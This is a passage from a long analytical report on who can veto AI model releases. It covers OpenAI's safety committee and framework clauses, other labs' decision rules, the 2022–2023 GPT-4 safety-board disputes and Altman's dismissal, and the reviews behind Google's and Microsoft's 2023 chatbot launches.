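On this reading, the committee has held a veto of its own since at least October 2025. It is less clear whether a launch needs the committee's approval or can go ahead unless the committee halts it. If approval is required, a busy or poorly informed committee blocks a launch by doing nothing. The California memorandum refers to both a power to halt and a right of approval, and leaves the right of approval to a separate contract between the nonprofit and the corporation. Not for Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, interprets the result in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) as approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a release.

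The agreements also make the veto harder to remove quietly. OpenAI must tell the California attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, though it doesn't need the attorney general's permission. Disputes go to a court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. A board that abolished the committee's power would have to explain how that was consistent with a promise that the committee would keep it.

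### What the committee knows and what it may consider

A committee needs safety information to decide when to halt a release. According to OpenAI's 2024 account, company leadership briefs the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee also has regular contact with the safety and security teams. The agreements also give Kolter the right to attend every meeting of the corporation's board and its committees and to receive whatever safety information the corporation's directors get.

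These rights cover only the information that the company gives its own directors. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff. Staff could question a test result in the weeks before a launch, which four part-time overseers would struggle to do from a briefing.

The agreements also require the corporation's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The same duty covers the committee's decisions. It is meant to move an existing player's ideal point on the earlier line of risk, rather than add a player. How far the point will move is hard to predict, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and a director could sincerely believe that a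 quick launch serves that mission.

### Counting the vetoes after absorption

Under the appendix alone, the only clear veto player is the chief executive or a delegate, who must agree before any model is released. The board is a second if we count its power to reverse a decision as a veto and assume it learns of the decision before launch. The agreements add the SSC, and the corporation's new board can also be counted, since directors can normally overrule a chief executive. That makes at most four veto players (the chief executive, the SSC and the two boards), and the SAG isn't one of them.

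Two boards with nearly the same members will rarely disagree, so absorption reduces them to about one veto point. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the restructuring, pointed out that the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards were identical except for Kolter. Hedley also concluded that the overlap significantly undermined the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the corporation's directors, since its own directors would mostly be firing themselves.

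The committee also overlaps with the boards. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left it in 2024, but three of its four remaining members sat on both the nonprofit's and the corporation's boards. If the committee decides by majority, those three could outvote Kolter, the only member without a seat on the corporation's board. The agreements required at least one more director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year, but that director doesn't have to join the committee.

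That leaves the chief executive and the committee, or possibly just the chief executive. In the earlier example, a committee with an ideal of 30 kept releases below 60. If its members had come to share most of the chief executive's outlook, with an ideal of 45 compared with the chief executive's 50, the limit would rise to 90, and the committee would still have a veto but would hardly ever use it.

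The count could also be too low, because board membership is only a rough guide to directors' preferences. Directors who agree with the chief executive about most launches may disagree about a particularly dangerous one, and a legal duty to ignore profit gives them a reason to object.

### No known use of the veto

No public record appears to show the SSC halting or delaying a release. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether it had, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Kolter described the committee's power as the ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds weaker than the authority to require delays. The committee reviewed the safety assessment of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, and OpenAI released the model.

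Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control held by OpenAI's nonprofit was "illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the for-profit. That lack of evidence doesn't quite show that the control was illusory, because a veto can work without being used if the chief executive expects a refusal and strengthens the safeguards before asking. But because the committee's work is confidential, outsiders can't tell whether its veto is having this effect or the committee has come to defer to the company. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how often the committee asks for changes, without naming the models.

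The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 doesn't settle who can block a release either, because the announcement did not name the person or body that made the decision. The committee and the SAG seem to have been in place at the time. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three employees OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to both in October 2026. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed them as holding "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI". It also went to a Mission Advisory Council, which Appendix B does not mention.

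### Lower safeguards after a rival's release

A company's rules can weaken a gate without removing anyone's veto, by changing the standard that a model has to meet. OpenAI's framework has a clause of this kind for the situation in which another developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a system could raise the risk to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. If it can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, on three conditions:

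1. OpenAI judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this claim.

One weakness of the earlier calculation about rivals is that a competitor's intentions are easy to exaggerate. The need for confirmation addresses this because a model the competitor has already put on sale is harder to exaggerate.

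The first condition is also stricter than the calculation. In the example, the company released a model that raised the total expected harm from 2 to 2.8, a 40% increase that would be hard to dismiss as not meaningful. The clause does not account for the downsides of delay. It permits a change only if the extra risk is close to zero, although OpenAI itself judges how close.

The third condition is meant to prevent what OpenAI calls a "race to the bottom". Suppose safeguards had scores from 0 to 100, with OpenAI's at 80 and a careless rival's at 40. OpenAI could then go down to 41, and so could every other company with the same clause, provided each met the other conditions. None of them would fall below the rival, but the least careful developer would have set the standard for the rest. Whether this happened would depend on the first condition, since a fall from 80 to 41 by several large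 companies would probably raise the overall risk.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI has made an acknowledgement, but the comparison is harder to check because it depends on safeguard details that the two companies may not want to publish.

Rivals' releases can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployed models, among other factors. The framework attaches none of the three conditions to this step, so a rival's release could make the same safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI announcing any change in its requirements. The framework doesn't explain when a rival's release should be considered under the ordinary assessment and when it should fall under the special clause.

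### The 2026 framework and the unfinished rewrite

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document covers smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model.

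Under its framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further mitigations reduce the risk enough. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. This record could help with models already on the market, where the default favours keeping them there, because reviewers would have a list of warning signs the company had agreed to in advance. But the framework doesn't make withdrawal automatic when one of them appears.

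The new document's only addition to Appendix B on who decides is the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the European Union. Its directors oversee systemic risk "for EU purposes". They might be able to hold up a European release, although the framework gives them no explicit veto. Even an explicit veto might add little, because a parent company normally chooses its subsidiary's directors.

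Material changes to this framework go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", wording that again does not require their approval. OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that, according to the company, most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. The new version doesn't appear to have been published by early December, so nobody outside OpenAI can know whether it will give the SAG a veto, write the committee's power into the launch process, or leave the decision with the chief executive.

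OpenAI has set out new practices in separate posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and adds that the company is working on a framework to codify this. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes controls for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

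The delay matters because OpenAI said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It also promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated Astra as Critical for cyberattack under the existing framework, in its post *Path to Astra*. The post has a section on the safeguards that Critical capability requires, so OpenAI may have specified the safeguards without first updating the framework. Under Appendix B, leadership was responsible for judging whether these safeguards were good enough.

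### Decision rights at other companies

Most other developers' frameworks cover this subject more briefly. The comparison below uses the 2025 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 2.2, May), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 2, February), Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February) and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (August). Later revisions may differ.

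| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Who appoints whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | Board; SSC can halt a release under the 2025 agreements | Leadership appoints the SAG; the nonprofit's board appoints the corporation's directors |
| Anthropic | Staff, in a report on the model's capabilities | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No release-specific power; the board has its general authority | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some directors, up to a majority; the board oversees the chief executive |
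| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a response plan or safety case | An "appropriate" governance body, such as one of three internal councils | Not specified | Not specified |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified |
| Microsoft | Staff, in a recommendation for deployment | Executive officers or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified |
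| xAI | "Risk owners" are responsible for particular risks | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Anthropic's rule comes closest to giving two people in management a veto. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, together make the final determination about a model's capabilities and safeguards. If "together" means that both must agree, either can stop a release. However, the officer works for a company that the chief executive runs. Jared Kaplan, who became the officer in 2024, is also a co-founder of Anthropic, so dismissing him would harm the company more than dismissing an ordinary employee. Being a co-founder also makes him more likely to agree with the chief executive about most launches.

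Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, have a weaker role in individual launches. When the two officials decide that a model doesn't need stronger safeguards, they share the decision and the evidence with both bodies before going ahead, but the policy doesn't require either body's approval. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, and replacing directors takes too long to stop a release planned for next week. The board does approve changes to the policy, after consulting the trust, so Anthropic's chief executive can't rewrite the thresholds alone. OpenAI's chief executive can, though OpenAI's board can reverse the change. Anthropic has since revised its thresholds.

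Google DeepMind's framework is the only one in the table that gives the decision to a standing committee. A model that has reached a critical capability level becomes generally available only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. That would make the body a veto player, but the framework lists three such bodies joined by "and/or", so a reader can't tell which of them must agree. If management can choose among them, it can pick the one most likely to approve.

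At Meta and Microsoft, senior executives decide on releases, and the frameworks add no separate body that could block their decisions. Either company's board could still, in principle, order a halt under its ordinary corporate authority. Meta's board would be in a weak position to defy the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, because he controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace its directors.

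## GPT-4, the OpenAI–Microsoft safety board and the dismissal of Sam Altman, 2022 to 2023

Before OpenAI had a Safety Advisory Group, it reviewed its most powerful models with Microsoft, its largest investor, through a joint Deployment Safety Board created in 2021. Microsoft later tested GPT-4 on the public without the safety board's clearance, and a director of OpenAI's nonprofit found that two approvals reported by Sam Altman, the chief executive, were missing. The directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later.

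Much of the evidence comes from people who had fallen out with Altman. Several have since testified in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, who accused Altman and the company of abandoning its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026.

### A second key

Altman had proposed a similar safety board in an October 2015 email to Musk, when the two were planning OpenAI. He and Musk would be its first members, and he called it the "second key" for releases, which suggests a veto.

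Microsoft described the joint board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or use in a product. Staff prepared documents for the safety board on the risks they had found, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. Microsoft then separately reviewed the finished product with its filters in place. An OpenAI model intended for Bing, Microsoft's search engine, therefore had to pass two gates. The second review was based on evidence that wasn't available for the first, which is better than having several reviewers read the same report.

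Microsoft's paper doesn't name the safety board's members or explain how they voted. It also doesn't explain what would happen if they refused, so it is hard to tell whether the board was a veto player or an advisory body. The board's methods seem to have been rough at first. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, testified that they became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge.

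### GPT-4 in India

In 2022, months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Microsoft tested the model on Bing users in India. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in an investigation of Altman that The New Yorker published in April 2026, based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* recounts their finding that the users didn't know they were talking to GPT-4. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board.

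There were signs of a test at the time. On 23 November 2022, a user in India complained about a Microsoft chatbot code-named Sydney, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft launched the chatbot publicly the following February. It then told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". That did not explain which model people were using two years later. Microsoft at first denied having tested GPT-4 there but later confirmed it, Madhyamam reported.

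OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee told one of the independent directors about it after a board meeting, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, which summarises reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. Altman had attended the meeting but not mentioned the test.

Accounts differ on how much OpenAI is to blame. If OpenAI advised against the test, Microsoft ignored its partner's advice. But thezvi writes in *OpenAI #12*, a commentary on Hagey's reporting, that Altman allowed Microsoft to run it. Both could be true, for instance if OpenAI's staff objected and Altman did not pursue the matter.

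Microsoft could proceed without the safety board because it had access to the model, a search engine to put it in and users to try it on. It did not wait for the board's answer, so nobody had to overrule the board. The board was therefore not a veto player in this decision, just as Mitterrand was not one once the French government had found another route.

A veto over a partner that can go ahead alone works only if the partner expects a large enough penalty for doing so. Suppose that skipping a review saves the partner time worth 1 unit, and that being discovered carries a penalty of 5. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 0.5, so the partner does better by skipping the review. It will comply only if the chance of discovery is above 20%. A small test in one country, on users who can't tell which model they are using, is hard to discover. It was also doubtful that OpenAI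 would penalize Microsoft, because it relied on Microsoft for computing power and money, including $10 billion in 2023, and could hardly break off the partnership.

OpenAI could have physically enforced the safety board's veto by keeping the model where Bing's engineers couldn't access it until the board approved its release. This would have been difficult because OpenAI developed its models on Microsoft's computers.

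The test itself may have done little harm, and the stronger complaint is about the precedent it set. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, discussed the India test in court and said the company wanted safety processes "we know are being followed reliably". Thezvi sees a more lasting harm in the records of Sydney's conversations, which entered the training data of later models and, he thinks, may have affected those models permanently. If so, Microsoft's public launch probably contributed far more than the Indian test did.

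### Two missing approvals

In the winter of 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's account. Toner asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

The public accounts don't establish whether Altman knew that the other two approvals were missing, but an honest mistake would have misled the directors just as badly. A director who hears that specialists have approved a feature has little reason to examine it, so a false report of approval can let the feature bypass both the specialists' review and the directors' scrutiny.

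A veto is of little use to a board that relies on the person it oversees to tell it what there is to veto. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the directors informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Checking would have taken little effort. Two of the three approvals were missing, so a director who asked for the paperwork on one enhancement chosen at random would have had a two-in-three chance of finding a problem. Regular spot checks would also have given management a reason to verify its claims before making them.

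The directors had even less information about ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that they learned of the launch from social media and that she was used to the board not being informed, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). OpenAI's management had a possible excuse, because ChatGPT ran on a weaker model than GPT-4, the company presented it as a research preview, and few people expected it to become so popular. But since the directors heard of ChatGPT only after its release, they could only have objected by asking OpenAI to withdraw it.

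### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A year later there was a disagreement about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model, needed safety board review. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, she said this was incorrect. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, the company's senior lawyer, who contradicted Altman's account.

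This dispute was about which models needed review. The reviewers' power to refuse a model makes no difference if the chief executive can decide that the model doesn't need a review. Murati could check Altman's claim by asking Kwon directly. The directors met only occasionally, so they had fewer chances to do that.

It is less clear whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that Altman had released it without one. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director at the time, had included the episode in a memo to his fellow directors. But the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows that when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in October 2025 whether the model had gone through the safety board, he said he didn't know. The testimony is therefore good evidence that Altman misreported legal advice, but it does little to show that he released an unreviewed model.

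David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, based his opinion on the assumption that Molo's version was true. According to The Mendocino Voice, he said that a board cannot accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. That is a reasonable standard for a safety gate, because a company that excuses skipped reviews whenever the model proves safe will find out which reviews mattered only after one proves unsafe.

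### Four votes out of six

Altman often said in public that the board could fire him and that this was important. The directors had that power, but for a long time most of them were unlikely to use it. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year but had thought it impossible. He was waiting for a time when the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

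The makeup of OpenAI's board is an example of absorption. According to thezvi, the board once had nine directors, five of them loyal to Altman even without counting Sutskever. Three of his allies then left, and he did not get them replaced. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that this left three directors who worked at OpenAI (Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman) and three who didn't (Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora). The three independent directors needed a fourth vote for a majority, and only Sutskever was likely to provide it.

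Sutskever told the independent directors of his concerns, and they asked him for evidence. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to them, in a form that would disappear after they had read it. Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Farrow and Marantz saw staff memos, including some by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. They described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

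On Friday 17 November 2023, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Field, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). Toner later testified that there had been no single cause and described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

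### Evidence from one executive

The directors had found a source of information other than Altman, but they relied heavily on it. Sutskever testified that most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati. He hadn't spoken to Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, or to several other people the memo named as witnesses. He said that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him and hadn't thought to check it, but that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

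His caution about Altman partly explains the lack of checking. Every extra interview would have raised the chance that Altman heard of the plan, so the directors could not test their evidence without risking the secrecy that protected them. They might have avoided this problem if their own staff had routinely collected safety records, because a request for a document would then not have aroused suspicion.

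Relying on Murati as a source also limited what the directors could explain afterwards. According to thezvi, they made her interim chief executive without telling her why they had dismissed Altman, and they said little to anybody else, largely to avoid exposing her. Murati came to support Altman's return despite her strong complaints about him. She testified that he was capable of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

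### Why the directors gave way

Nobody had the legal power to overrule the directors. Four remained after Altman and Brockman left the board, so the three independents still had a majority even after Sutskever changed his mind. They gave way because of other people's threats.

OpenAI's staff made the most direct threat. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. McCauley testified that the directors had heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Staff also had a financial interest in Altman's return, because his dismissal had put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

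Microsoft made the staff's threat to resign believable by announcing that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. Mass resignations are usually hard to organise because each person risks ending up alone and jobless. But an employee who left OpenAI that week could expect to work with the same colleagues, again under Altman, at the company that already supplied OpenAI's computing power.

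The offer also changed what the directors could achieve by refusing to reinstate Altman. They had hoped for an OpenAI with a different chief executive, but now they might be left with an almost empty one, with Altman and most of its researchers at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors had no authority. Even a director who cared only about safety could reasonably prefer to have Altman back. As in India, Microsoft could proceed without the approval of the people who were supposed to have a veto.

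On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors spoke to Anthropic about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever testified that he was very unhappy with the idea and that the other directors were much more open to it. The talks were extremely brief, and he recalled that they ended because of practical obstacles Anthropic raised.

Sutskever described a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that it would be consistent. Her answer sounded alarming to people whose jobs were at stake, but it made sense for a director of a nonprofit whose purpose was to benefit humanity rather than to preserve a company. A veto holder also needs to be able to take this position, because a threat to destroy the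 company works only on someone who won't accept its destruction. Sutskever could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but not in this case. He signed the letter calling for Altman's return and later said he had been trying to save the company.

Altman returned as chief executive on 21 November. Toner and McCauley resigned as directors, and Sutskever lost his seat too. Of the four, only D'Angelo stayed. The new board also included Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chair and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary (Robison, 2023). The departing directors hadn't lost on every point, since Altman didn't regain his board seat until March 2024, after an outside law firm had investigated the dismissal.

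Thezvi thinks that OpenAI could have carried on under another chief executive if the directors had handled the dismissal differently. Some evidence supports this. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, and he described the process as "rushed", which he blamed on the directors' inexperience. Explaining the decision on the first day, with examples, might have divided the staff before they united behind Altman. But Microsoft could still have hired them, and the share sale would still have put money at stake. Better preparation would probably have improved the directors' chances without making success likely.

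### The law firm's review and Altman's reply

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company.

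According to the summary, the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. This is consistent with TechCrunch's report that the India test was one of the red flags that led to the dismissal. The missing approvals and the India test bothered the directors mainly as evidence that they were not getting reliable information, and they don't seem to have concluded that GPT-4 was too dangerous to release. Soon after she left, Toner similarly wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

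The dismissal was therefore not a veto of any release, though it bore directly on whether the directors could ever have used a veto. WilmerHale's review is less helpful on that question because OpenAI published only a summary. The summary does not mention the safety board, so outsiders can't see how the lawyers weighed the approvals or the India test. The firm also reported to a committee of the new board, which was created by the deal that brought Altman back, but Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers.

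When he testified in May 2026, Altman rejected the descriptions of him as dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." OpenAI called Musk's lawsuit an attempt to hold back a competitor of Musk's own AI company. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jury was deciding Musk's claims about the nonprofit, so its verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors about the safety board.

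Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. However, in December 2023, a month after the dismissal, OpenAI announced that a new advisory group would send safety reports to the directors as well as to executives, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). Under this plan, the directors would no longer have to rely on the chief executive alone to learn the reviewers' conclusions.

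## Google's and Microsoft's reviews in the chatbot race of 2023

ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched without telling its directors, also put pressure on reviewers at much larger companies. Google and Microsoft had each spent years building a process to check whether AI products were safe and fair. Within four months of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, both had released chatbots despite warnings from staff whose job was to look for problems.

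### Google's refusals before ChatGPT

Google adopted seven AI Principles in 2018, after employees objected to its work on a military drone project. To apply them, Google set up a responsible innovation team to do initial assessments, a group of senior experts, and a council of senior executives for the hardest cases. In six months it conducted more than 100 reviews and held back a few products, including a general-purpose facial recognition service.

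Google's reviewers could stop some products themselves. *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated Google summary, says they decided whether Google should pursue an application, but senior executives decided if the application might affect several products. *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, published by Google in 2022, lists "non-approval" as a possible result of a review and calls the executives' group the Advanced Technology Review Council. Google wanted chatbots for search and many other products, so under these rules the council had the final decision on them.

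A product team could also skip review. According to the 2022 post, a team "can request" a review before launch. In *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal, two employees said product reviews were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children's products.

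Google refused to release chatbots for years. Its researchers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer worked on one called Meena, later renamed LaMDA, and pushed for a public demonstration. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article on Fox Business, reports that Google's leaders rejected even a limited release of Meena because it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. By the end of 2022, LaMDA had gone through eleven reviews, according to Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), and outsiders could try it only in an experimental app called AI Test Kitchen.

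These refusals don't show that the reviewers had independent power, because the executives had their own reasons for caution. Earlier controversies had made them worry about Google's reputation and about search advertising, which supplied most of the nearly $283 billion in 2022 revenue at its parent company, Alphabet. While reviewers and executives agreed, a real veto would have looked the same as advice that the executives happened to like.

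ChatGPT divided executives from reviewers by changing what the executives wanted. On the risk scale described earlier, an executive whose ideal risk level is 20 would reject a chatbot with a risk level of 45, but one whose ideal is 50 would accept it. If competition moves the executive's ideal from 20 to 50 while the reviewer's stays at 20, the company releases the chatbot only if the reviewer has no veto.

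Google's caution had also hurt the company. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 and founded Character, whose role-playing chatbots reached the public in 2022. Google had not released such a product under its own name, but people could use one anyway.

### The fast track

In December 2022, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declared a "code red" and invited the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to review its AI plans. A New York Times report from January 2023, republished in Khaleej Times, describes a slide presentation on those plans. Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year. It would use a fast track called the "Green Lane" to push the staff who checked for fairness and ethics to approve products more quickly. It would also find ways for development teams to review their own work and "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted.

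Jen Gennai, who ran Google's responsible innovation team, attended a meeting of the company's Advanced Technology Review Council and later described it to her staff. The New York Times heard a recording of her description. By her account, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer and a member of the council, told the executives that AI was the company's priority, asked for their concerns and added, "Let's get in line." Some of them replied that they would maintain safety standards. These details come from *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, Communications Today's reprint of the newspaper's April 2023 investigation.

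Gennai prepared her own team for compromises too. Google scored products' readiness for release in several categories. Bloomberg reported that child safety still required 100%, but Gennai told the team in December that 80 or 85% might be enough for fairness.

Meta, like Google, was under pressure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Meta employees were circulating memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

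### Two accounts of the Bard evaluation

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and asked employees to test it before the public launch. One tester called it "a pathological liar", according to Bloomberg. Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. Nearly 7,000 people saw an employee's post in an internal group pleading with Google not to launch Bard.

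In March, two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking the release. They thought Bard wasn't ready despite its safeguards. People familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said she overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

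Gennai gave a different account. She told The New York Times that reviewers weren't supposed to judge whether Bard should proceed, because it was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the document and added risks to it. She told Bloomberg that she had then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

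In both accounts, the reviewers had no veto. It is unclear whether the senior leaders knew that two specialists had wanted to block the launch. From a longer list of risks, executives could learn what might go wrong, but not that the people who studied the safeguards thought them inadequate. Google's leaders may not have heard about the specialists' objection, while OpenAI's directors had heard about approvals that didn't exist.

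Gennai's explanation also relies heavily on the word "experiment". AI Test Kitchen was an experimental app too, but it went through several reviews. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* quotes an anonymous former employee who rudely rejected her defence that Bard was only a preview product, though this is only one person's account. Bloomberg's sources also said that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive flaws in products labelled as experiments. If the label also stopped reviewers from recommending against a launch, whoever chose it could disable part of the safety gate, much as a chief executive can by deciding that a model needs no review.

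The reviewers took a personal risk by objecting. Bloomberg's sources said Google had told safety and ethics staff not to get in the way of generative AI products or try to kill them. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team, had lost their jobs in 2020 and 2021 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Google disputed that it had fired Gebru and said Mitchell had broken its code of conduct. In January 2023, Alphabet announced about 12,000 layoffs.

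Delay would give Microsoft more time alone with an AI search engine, but releasing an unready product could also hurt Google. Shares of its parent company, Alphabet, fell 8% the day investors learned that Bard had made a factual error about a NASA telescope, the Associated Press reported in the Arizona Daily Star.

The reviewers' objections may have changed the terms of the launch. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates. If so, the reviewers had some influence even without a veto, but only over how Google released Bard.

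### Bing's launch and the five-turn limit

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had already concluded in the summer of 2022 that OpenAI's technology was ready, and he pushed every product team to adopt it. Microsoft had less to lose than Google because Bing was a distant second in search and a small part of Microsoft's business. Microsoft told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would add $2 billion a year in revenue.

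Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, led by Natasha Crampton, wrote the company's rules for AI products. Five current and former employees told The New York Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce them. About ten months before the release of Google's Bard, Microsoft's ethicists and other staff had warned that the technology behind the company's planned chatbot could spread disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Three people involved said ethics experts could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its systems. Crampton replied that experts from across Microsoft had worked on Bing and that key people had access to the training data.

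*The new Bing* (2023) reports that Microsoft staff began trying to provoke harmful responses from GPT-4, without any added safeguards, in late summer 2022. Later they repeatedly did the same with the Bing chatbot. To measure the chatbot's behaviour at scale, they had an AI system simulate users' conversations with it and used GPT-4 to label the harmful ones. The public accounts don't identify any reviewer whose refusal would have stopped the launch, and Microsoft had already gone ahead in India without the joint safety board's clearance.

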